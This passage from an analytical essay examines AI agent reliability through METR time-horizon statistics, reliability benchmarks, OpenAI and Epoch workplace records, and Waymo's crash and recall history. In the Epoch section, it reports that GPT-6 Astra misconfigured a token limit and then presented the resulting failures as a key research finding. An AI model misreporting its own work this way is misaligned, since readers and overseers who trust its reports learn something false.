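The ratio roughly doubles between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but the last row gives reason to doubt that reliability has fallen behind. For that row, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. This hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon is a quarter shorter. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten it, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

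A long tail of errors would produce occasional failures on easy tasks, but the formula has no separate term for them. METR tried other curves, including one with a 0.5% failure rate on even the easiest tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes that large could account for the whole increase in the ratio. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same steepness, k, and therefore the same ratio. So METR's data don't show that the ratio has changed, and they are too noisy to show that it is stable.

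METR regards the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, but METR (2026) acknowledges that the two horizons aren't fully independent estimates, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Both are read from a curve with only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at tasks it rarely completes can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

The same problem is much worse at 99%, and METR doesn't report that horizon. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. Broken tasks would also distort the results more, as wrong labels do on MNIST. The choice of curve matters even more. From the rounded figures in the table, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, or about five minutes with the easy failures removed.

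METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the horizons at lower success rates. If it does, models will become more reliable on tasks of a fixed length as their horizons grow. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, going from 90% to 99% success on such tasks takes about a 16-fold increase in the 50% horizon. That is four doublings, or about 17 months at 131 days per doubling. If the ratio is ten, it takes about 25 months. Both estimates assume that failures on easy tasks disappear along with the rest, which the alternative curves give some reason to doubt.

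### Reanalyses of METR's data

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis from October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal increases in time horizon mean equal increases in ability. They used item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models, and compared that difficulty with how long the task took people.

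Among tasks lasting about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

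Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, while the curves for the strongest models barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their own measure of ability, which doesn't convert difficulty into human time, followed METR's graph almost perfectly. But they warn that the relation between time and difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than a day.

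*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) examined the times humans took to complete METR's tasks. METR treats these times as exact and ignores failed attempts, although it relied on an expert's estimate for the roughly 29% of tasks without usable timings. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

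An error that lengthens every task's measured time by the same factor moves the whole line up without making it steeper. Using stronger engineers to time the harder tasks is one error that could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data from METR.

The evidence for growth so far is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single horizon, but the shape of that growth is uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, fits four growth curves that match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Moss also claims in the title that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

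### Comparing agents with people

A fixed success threshold such as 50% or 80% may be the wrong test for long tasks, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, the point where their success curves cross. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

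The human results are a weak standard for comparison. On the fitted curve, people have only a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and METR downplays these figures because its testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. A company's own engineers would presumably do much better.

The crossing point is also very sensitive to the slopes of the two curves. Its logarithm is the difference between the curves' starting levels divided by the difference between their slopes, so it grows without limit as the slopes become equal. Human success declines more gently with task length than AI success did, and the gap in slopes had almost closed by Claude Opus 4.5. But METR's experiment with Opus 4.6 shows that failures on easy tasks also flatten a model's curve, so a model could move closer to human reliability on this measure by making more careless mistakes.

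Comparing agents with people is still useful for easy tasks. METR cites research in which people failed at 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. An agent that fails equally often may be as dependable as a person, though it may fail in stranger ways.

### Twelve measures of reliability

You can learn little from time horizons about how an agent behaves from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds.

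Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agent's tools fail at random. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, same actions, same order and similar cost on every run | Little improvement, and smaller models often do as well or better |
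| Robustness | Success despite faulty tools, changed formats or reworded instructions | Most were already near the maximum on the first two, with modest gains on the third |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence is closer to the true success rate, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | Far fewer violations |

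The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Over 24 months it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster on both.

The choice of measures explains some of this. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. That is a good reason, but the omission also removes one of the areas where newer models improved most. Robustness to faulty tools and changed formats makes up two ninths of the score and had little room to rise. Another two ninths depends on whether an agent takes the same steps at the same cost each time, which might matter to an auditor but probably not to a passenger who gets the right refund. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users may want to leave out the measures of consistent steps.

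The formula for consistent results also favours agents that always fail. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task. It gets 1 for always succeeding, 1 for always failing and 0 for succeeding half the time. Suppose a small model solves four tasks out of ten on every run and never solves the other six. A larger model solves the same four every time and the other six on four runs out of five:

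| | Accuracy | Consistency of results | Tasks solved on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 1.00 | 40% |
| Larger model | 88% | 0.62 | 40% |

The larger model is better for almost any purpose but scores much lower on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but the formula would produce the same pattern whenever larger models start to solve tasks that smaller ones never could.

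The last column of the table is a fairer test for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, and the larger model shows no improvement on it. Rabanser and colleagues report a similar gap in the real data, where agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it consistently. Many models also remain sensitive to harmless rewording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". The overall score probably understates progress, but its weighting can't explain the inconsistency or the sensitivity to rewording.

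Faulty tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the main results use only the other 26. Nearly every agent's confidence matched its results better on these 26 than on all 50, because correct work was no longer marked wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

In 130 runs (26 tasks, five runs each), an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail only about once. The study is therefore large enough to compare agents that fail often, but too small to distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.9%. The newest models in it are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

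### What a score near 100% shows

Some benchmarks have gone from almost impossible to almost solved during the same period. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

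The error rate on unfamiliar puzzles fell from 97% to 4.2% in 18 months, a 23-fold cut. This is strong evidence that models had not reached a floor on such puzzles. But a score of 95.8% is only about 1.4 nines of reliability, and most of the dispute about the long tail concerns the third nine (99.9%) and beyond.

A perfect score wouldn't settle that dispute either, because a small test can't reveal rare errors, as with MNIST. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent puzzles, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 puzzles without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to puzzles like those in the test, given under the same conditions.

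The test set-up can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive ones whose rules the player has to discover. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored below 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

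## Records of AI agents doing real work

Benchmark designers mostly pick tasks that a program can grade. Employees give AI agents whatever work they have, often with vague instructions, so records of that work are a better guide to how agents perform in practice. OpenAI has published the most detailed records so far. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finished 46% without help by November 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure, which was 23% in March, comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

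Success rates vary widely by type of work, which the average doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two, the average success rate would be 52%. If checks made up three quarters of the work, it would be about 66%, with no change in the agents.

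### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI described its method in an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), and may have changed it since. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Its graph of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people doing most of its tasks.

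The word "unassisted" matters because, in the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with failing half of all three-hour tasks, because the intern works under human direction.

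Researchers use the agents heavily despite the failures. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves about an hour on average, ignoring the cost of computing. Delegating saves time on average at any success rate above 11%, so researchers have good reason to delegate even tasks the agent will probably fail.

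Google gave comparable figures in the model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares them with OpenAI's. The essay's ratios imply that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested agents by the standard it sets for its employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

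In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded AI agents' work against a list of requirements for each task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had handed in any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The newer versions that Hong tested in November also fell short.

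The models did well at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 put too much information into one chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, even though it had been given many examples. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

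GPT-6 Astra's failure involved a token limit, which is a routine setting rather than a strange case. The model is strong by other measures, winning 98% of its runs at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, a long strategy game. The second mistake was more serious because a reader who trusted the report would have learned something false. In 2025 many failures were easier to spot. When Scale AI tested agents on freelance projects, the best one completed 2.5% to a client's standard, and 35.7% of the failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, such as truncated videos and empty folders. An empty folder does little harm because nobody would mistake it for finished work. The two sets of tasks are too different to show that the typical failure has changed.

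Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it means the average score could stay at 65% while models took over one task after another.

Results from other workplaces are similarly mixed. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten problems from companies' private code, such as calculating taxes or moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, at 38.8%. The 640 scored runs work out to eight attempts per problem for each of the eight set-ups, so Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 31 of 80 attempts. Replacing one of the ten problems could change its score by up to ten points. In an MIT study of many more occupations, reported by Fortune (2026),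 models had lower success rates on skilled legal and IT work than on text-based tasks from construction and maintenance.

### Naam's gap between benchmarks and work

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a November essay by the futurist and novelist Naam, questions whether AI will soon improve itself at explosive speed and argues that forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong curves. It converts models' scores on Epoch's capability index into the time horizons that METR would be expected to measure. At 80% success, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, is 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either source implies.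 If so, forecasts based on those sources predict too much progress too soon.

One of the three objections Naam lists is that the capability index may be a poor basis for the conversion. We can check this by leaving the index out. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is just over an hour, five times OpenAI's 12 minutes, although the agents at OpenAI were newer. If METR's horizons kept doubling every 89 to 131 days for the next seven months, they would be 15 to 26 times OpenAI's figure by September. This rough calculation suggests that the index does not account for most of the gap.

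Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This would most affect Naam's largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare each company's agents with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare the companies' agents with estimates for the same models.

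Anthropic could still get better results on its own work. It has published less detail than OpenAI, and Naam complains that it made METR redact the strongest evidence from a report on how much its models speed up research. The public evidence does not suggest full automation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its tasks still shows zero at the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy.

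The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging to a comparison at 80%. Real work includes requests that nobody could complete, such as reproducing a result from deleted data. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Under METR's formula with k equal to 1, including that 15% cuts the 80% horizon by 75%, but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

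OpenAI's figures somewhat resemble the example, in which impossible tasks raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from 4 to 11. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon. The classifier would have a similar effect if it marked some successes as failures. But neither problem explains the whole gap, because the 50% horizon is also far below the roughly 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6.

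Real work seems to be much harder for agents than METR's tasks, though "tens of times" probably overstates how much less capable they are at it. Some of the remaining difference will come from unclear instructions, which would slow a person down too. The best way to find out how much would be to give people a random sample of the tasks agents failed, with the same instructions and no chance to ask questions.

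### When people delegate harder tasks

Naam's claim that growth is slow is weaker than the claim about the gap. At OpenAI, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% after March. If the later figure describes October, the 50% horizon grew three- to sixfold in seven months, depending on how steeply success falls with task length. METR's trends imply three- to fivefold growth over the same period, so in-house progress at the 50% level roughly matched progress on the benchmark.

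A fixed share of impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon without changing its growth rate, so it can't explain why that horizon lagged. Either agents improved less on short tasks than on long ones, or the short tasks got harder. The first explanation would support the view that reliability trails capability.

OpenAI found that researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level work to agents between January and August. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. That work kept growing, and so did technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did.

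A change in the mix can hide a lot of progress. With invented success rates that match OpenAI's two averages:

| | Success in March | Success in autumn | Share of tasks in March | Share of tasks in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 28% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Open-ended tasks | 3% | 22% | 20% | 50% |
| All tasks | 23% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

If researchers had kept delegating the March mix of tasks, the autumn average would have been 60%. The opposite effect can also occur, as people learn which tasks agents are good at and stop delegating the rest. The growth in higher-level work suggests that the first effect was larger at OpenAI, but the company's published categories are too broad to measure either effect.

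Something similar may have happened to short tasks. Once agents could handle an afternoon's work, researchers could include many easy ten-minute jobs in one larger request. The ten-minute jobs they still delegated separately might then be the awkward ones. This is speculation, but it would make the 80% horizon grow slowly even if agents were improving at every job.

Records of agents' work leave out the work that people don't delegate. Narayanan expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Agents could therefore reach a 99% success rate on delegated tasks while people still did the hardest part of the job. Narayanan sees this as a useful safeguard because it keeps people involved.

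### Looking for rare failures in company records

When AI agents fail 20% to 75% of the time, most failures must come from common problems, such as unclear instructions or poor judgement, which makes a long tail of rare errors hard to detect. The differences in failure rate between types of work are not evidence of a tail either, since coding for inference is an everyday activity at an AI company.

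Company records could still show the long tail of errors better than any benchmark, because they are so much larger. If employees delegated 100,000 five-minute tasks a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce 100 failures to study. But those failures would be hard to find, because a classifier that wrongly marked 1% of successes as failures would add about 1,000 false alarms. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could make this worse by removing unusual cases, whose outcomes are often hard to judge.

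OpenAI's figures also describe one organisation, with its own tools and employees who know the models unusually well. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. A law firm or hospital would have different common tasks and a different long tail.

A company could learn much more by saving a random sample of delegated tasks, with the code and data as they were at the time, and testing each new model on it. It would need to keep the solutions out of the training data and have people attempt some of the tasks to find the impossible ones. If newer models failed mainly on tasks unlike anything else in the sample, the long tail would have become the main obstacle. If they kept failing on ordinary tasks, improving their judgement would matter more than covering rare cases.

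## The record of self-driving cars

Records of AI agents at work go back only a few months, but engineers have been trying to make cars drive themselves since the 1980s. Driving is therefore the longest test so far of whether a learned system can get through a long tail. Andrej Karpathy based his "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work, on his experience running Tesla's self-driving programme between 2017 and 2022. He loosely estimated to Patel in October 2025 that Tesla gained two or three nines in those five years and had more to go.

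At that pace, each nine takes between 20 months and two and a half years. Karpathy didn't define what the nines count, so this rough estimate of the time needed to match human drivers assumes they measure the share of trips without a mistake. Patel put human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles. With ten-mile trips, that is one mistake every 40,000 trips, or 4.6 nines. A team that starts with a 90% demonstration has one nine and needs 3.6 more, which would take six to nine years.

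### Predictions and what happened

In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the product was very close. Others made the same mistake in public:

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
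| 2016 | Ford: a driverless car for ride-hailing, in volume, by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut down their self-driving venture in 2022 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| 2021 | Steven Novella: driverless cars will succeed, at least to some extent | Waymo operates in 15 US metropolitan areas |

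People remember predictions like these partly because they failed, so the list probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. Brin was off by only about three years. Karpathy, who takes self-driving to mean that people no longer need a driving licence, would not consider the job finished even now.

### Waymo's crash rates

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply roughly these numbers:

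| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Human drivers in these areas already complete about 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, and Waymo completes about 99.99993%. If each tenfold reduction in the crash rate counts as one "nine" of reliability, human drivers have more than five nines and Waymo adds three quarters of another.

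The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, with more weight on the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human any-injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It doesn't correct the other two rows for underreporting. Crashes count regardless of who caused them or whether the injured person was in the Waymo car.

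The 95% figure depends on only three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true average for this distance could be from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes (95% confidence interval), so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo might also be missing a few cases, because it confirms serious injuries from police reports, which it can't always get. Figures for single cities are much less reliable. In June, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none 30% of the time. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

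Waymo's method for comparing its crashes with those of human drivers comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo helped to produce most of this research, but the crash reports are public and anyone can repeat the count. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety aids, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer claims, respectively.

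The airbag figures suggest that Waymo is still improving. An earlier count, used in a worked example on its safety page, was 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The next 200 million miles added about 46, or 0.23 per million. The rate halved, a gain of about a third of a nine, while total mileage nearly quadrupled. Some of the drop could come from a different mix of cities or from changes in how Waymo counts.

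Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, 88 of 183, are rear-end collisions. Waymo has only 48% fewer of these than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer intersection crashes and 93% fewer pedestrian crashes. The published counts don't separate the collisions in which Waymo's car was hit from behind. If most are of that kind, better software could prevent only some of them, because the rest depend on how other people drive.

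The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles, and covers cities with little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

Regulators' data alone isn't enough to calculate the same rates for Tesla. All operators must report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, which doesn't require mileage, but a mix can't show whether any of them is safer than a human driver. Tesla's first robotaxis also carried employees who could step in to prevent a crash, so a low crash count would be weak evidence of how the software performs alone.

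Waymo's results don't carry over to all driving software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

### Failures that came back

A fleet's crash rate can fall while its cars keep mishandling one particular situation. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars slowed down or stopped and then drove past. Waymo said it had finished updating its software by mid-November 2025, and in December it issued a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. (A recall of this kind is a software update, and the cars stay on the road.)

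Most of the known violations happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. This suggests that the problem has become rarer, though a car gets a citation only if someone notices the violation.

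Errors around closed freeway lanes were harder to fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June. This was its fourth safety recall in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026).

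Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, and its cars failed again. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways over "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other cities. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over their handling of closed lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

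It is unclear whether Waymo's latest fix has also failed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incursions between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated its software, and three more cars a few days later. California dates a three-car incident to November 5. If these are the same three cars, they drove into the closure before the update, and the incident is not evidence that the update failed.

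The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June. If it kept up that pace, eight incursions in just over five weeks is about one every 2.6 million miles, which is rarer than Waymo's injury crashes and better than six nines per mile. But a road crew cares about how often a car enters a closed lane when it reaches one, and that failure rate must be much higher. An average over all miles can hide a serious weakness in one situation, much as average loss does in a language model.

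### Edge cases and remote help

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Waymo said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more readily, but only another large outage would properly test this change.

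Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks problems like these will persist. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. Koopman's team once found a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction sites.

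Some edge cases are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The scenes contain the same objects and differ mainly in whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

Koopman argues that companies can't fix every edge case through training, because there are too many combinations and because retraining on a known failure doesn't always work. Koopman cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. The cause may be end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Koopman speculates that it is hard to work out which new examples will remove a bad behaviour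 from such a network.

Part of this argument is true by definition, because Koopman counts every mistake by a car without an equipment defect as an edge case. No driving record could therefore show that edge cases had stopped mattering. The claim about retraining is easier to test, and Waymo's record partly supports it. The June recall did not end the freeway incursions, and the school-bus violations continued for months after the first update. If the citations really have stopped since then, some persistent failures can be fixed.

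Koopman accepts that the aim is not to catch every edge case but to catch enough of them for the remaining risk to be tolerable. Koopman thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to make decisions when the software has low confidence, for example about whether a traffic light is red. For this to be safe, four things have to go right:

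- The car has to detect that it needs help, which is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar situations.
- The remote worker has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request.
- The worker needs enough time and control over the car to solve the problem.
- The worker must rarely make mistakes, because the car often can't correct them.

Koopman also wants companies to plan for many cars needing help at once, as in a power cut.

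Waymo says its remote staff provide extra information in uncommon situations and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry best practice. Karpathy, who says he knows nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system, suspects that people are more involved than passengers realise. He thinks the companies have moved the driver out of sight rather than removed them. Either way, Waymo's crash rates are for software and people working together, and how often the software would crash without the people is unknown.

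### Scaling laws for driving

Waymo has also studied whether driving models improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each model receives five seconds of movement on a road and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users. It predicts small movements much as a language model predicts words.

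Loss fell steadily as compute grew, but a power law with a floor fitted the results significantly better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect that the floor comes from their limited data set, the overlap between many of the training examples, and the models' input, which gave only a basic description of each scene. If they are right, more data and richer input would lower the floor. The floor could also reflect real unpredictability, since nobody can be sure what a pedestrian will do in the next 11 seconds.

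Lower loss also led to better driving in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each model a route and let it drive for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Models trained with more compute failed less often. The fitted curve again had a floor, but the largest compute budget was only a little over a hundred times the smallest, too narrow a range to establish that failures follow a power law at all.

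These results don't show whether scale helps in rare situations. The researchers chose interesting and varied test scenarios, but they reported the total number of failures without separating common situations from rare ones. Nearly all the improvement might have come from busy but ordinary junctions. Their measure also penalises a car for being much more cautious than the human driver, even though caution may be the right response to something strange.

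Data seem to matter more for driving than model size does. With the same compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the compute for training examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because so much driving data shows cars going straight that models need more of it to learn the less common kinds of driving. They also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which raising the share of long-tail scenarios in the training data improved performance significantly. The counting model and Mobileye's noise model would both predict this. For a direct test, Waymo could run all 84 models on a set of lane closures and stopped school buses and check whether failures fall as fast there as they do overall.

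### A long delay and a low crash rate

Sceptics can point out that Waymo had to take its cars off the freeway 12 years after Karpathy's perfect ride, and optimists that its cars have driven 271 million miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused. Both are right, because a robotaxi company can't launch until its cars are about as safe as people, who injure someone only about once every 265,000 miles. The delay therefore reflects how good human drivers are as much as how slowly machines improve. In a job where people make a mistake once in 100 tries, a machine would need several fewer tenfold cuts in its error rate to match them.

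Waymo also controls how much of the long tail its cars encounter. It chooses the cities and types of road, and it can withdraw from a road that causes trouble, as it did with freeways. A company that sold cars to the public for use anywhere would have much less control. The good crash figures therefore show that a learned system with human help can drive more safely than the average driver on city streets in places without much snow, but not that it could do so everywhere.

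The record is strong evidence that systems built on neural networks can be reliable enough for dangerous work, but weaker evidence that scaling makes them reliable. Waymo improved its sensors, software, training data and remote support while its models grew, and public data can't separate the effects. The failures with school buses and closed lanes seem to fit better with Wentworth's expectation that problems would have to be patched one at a time forever.

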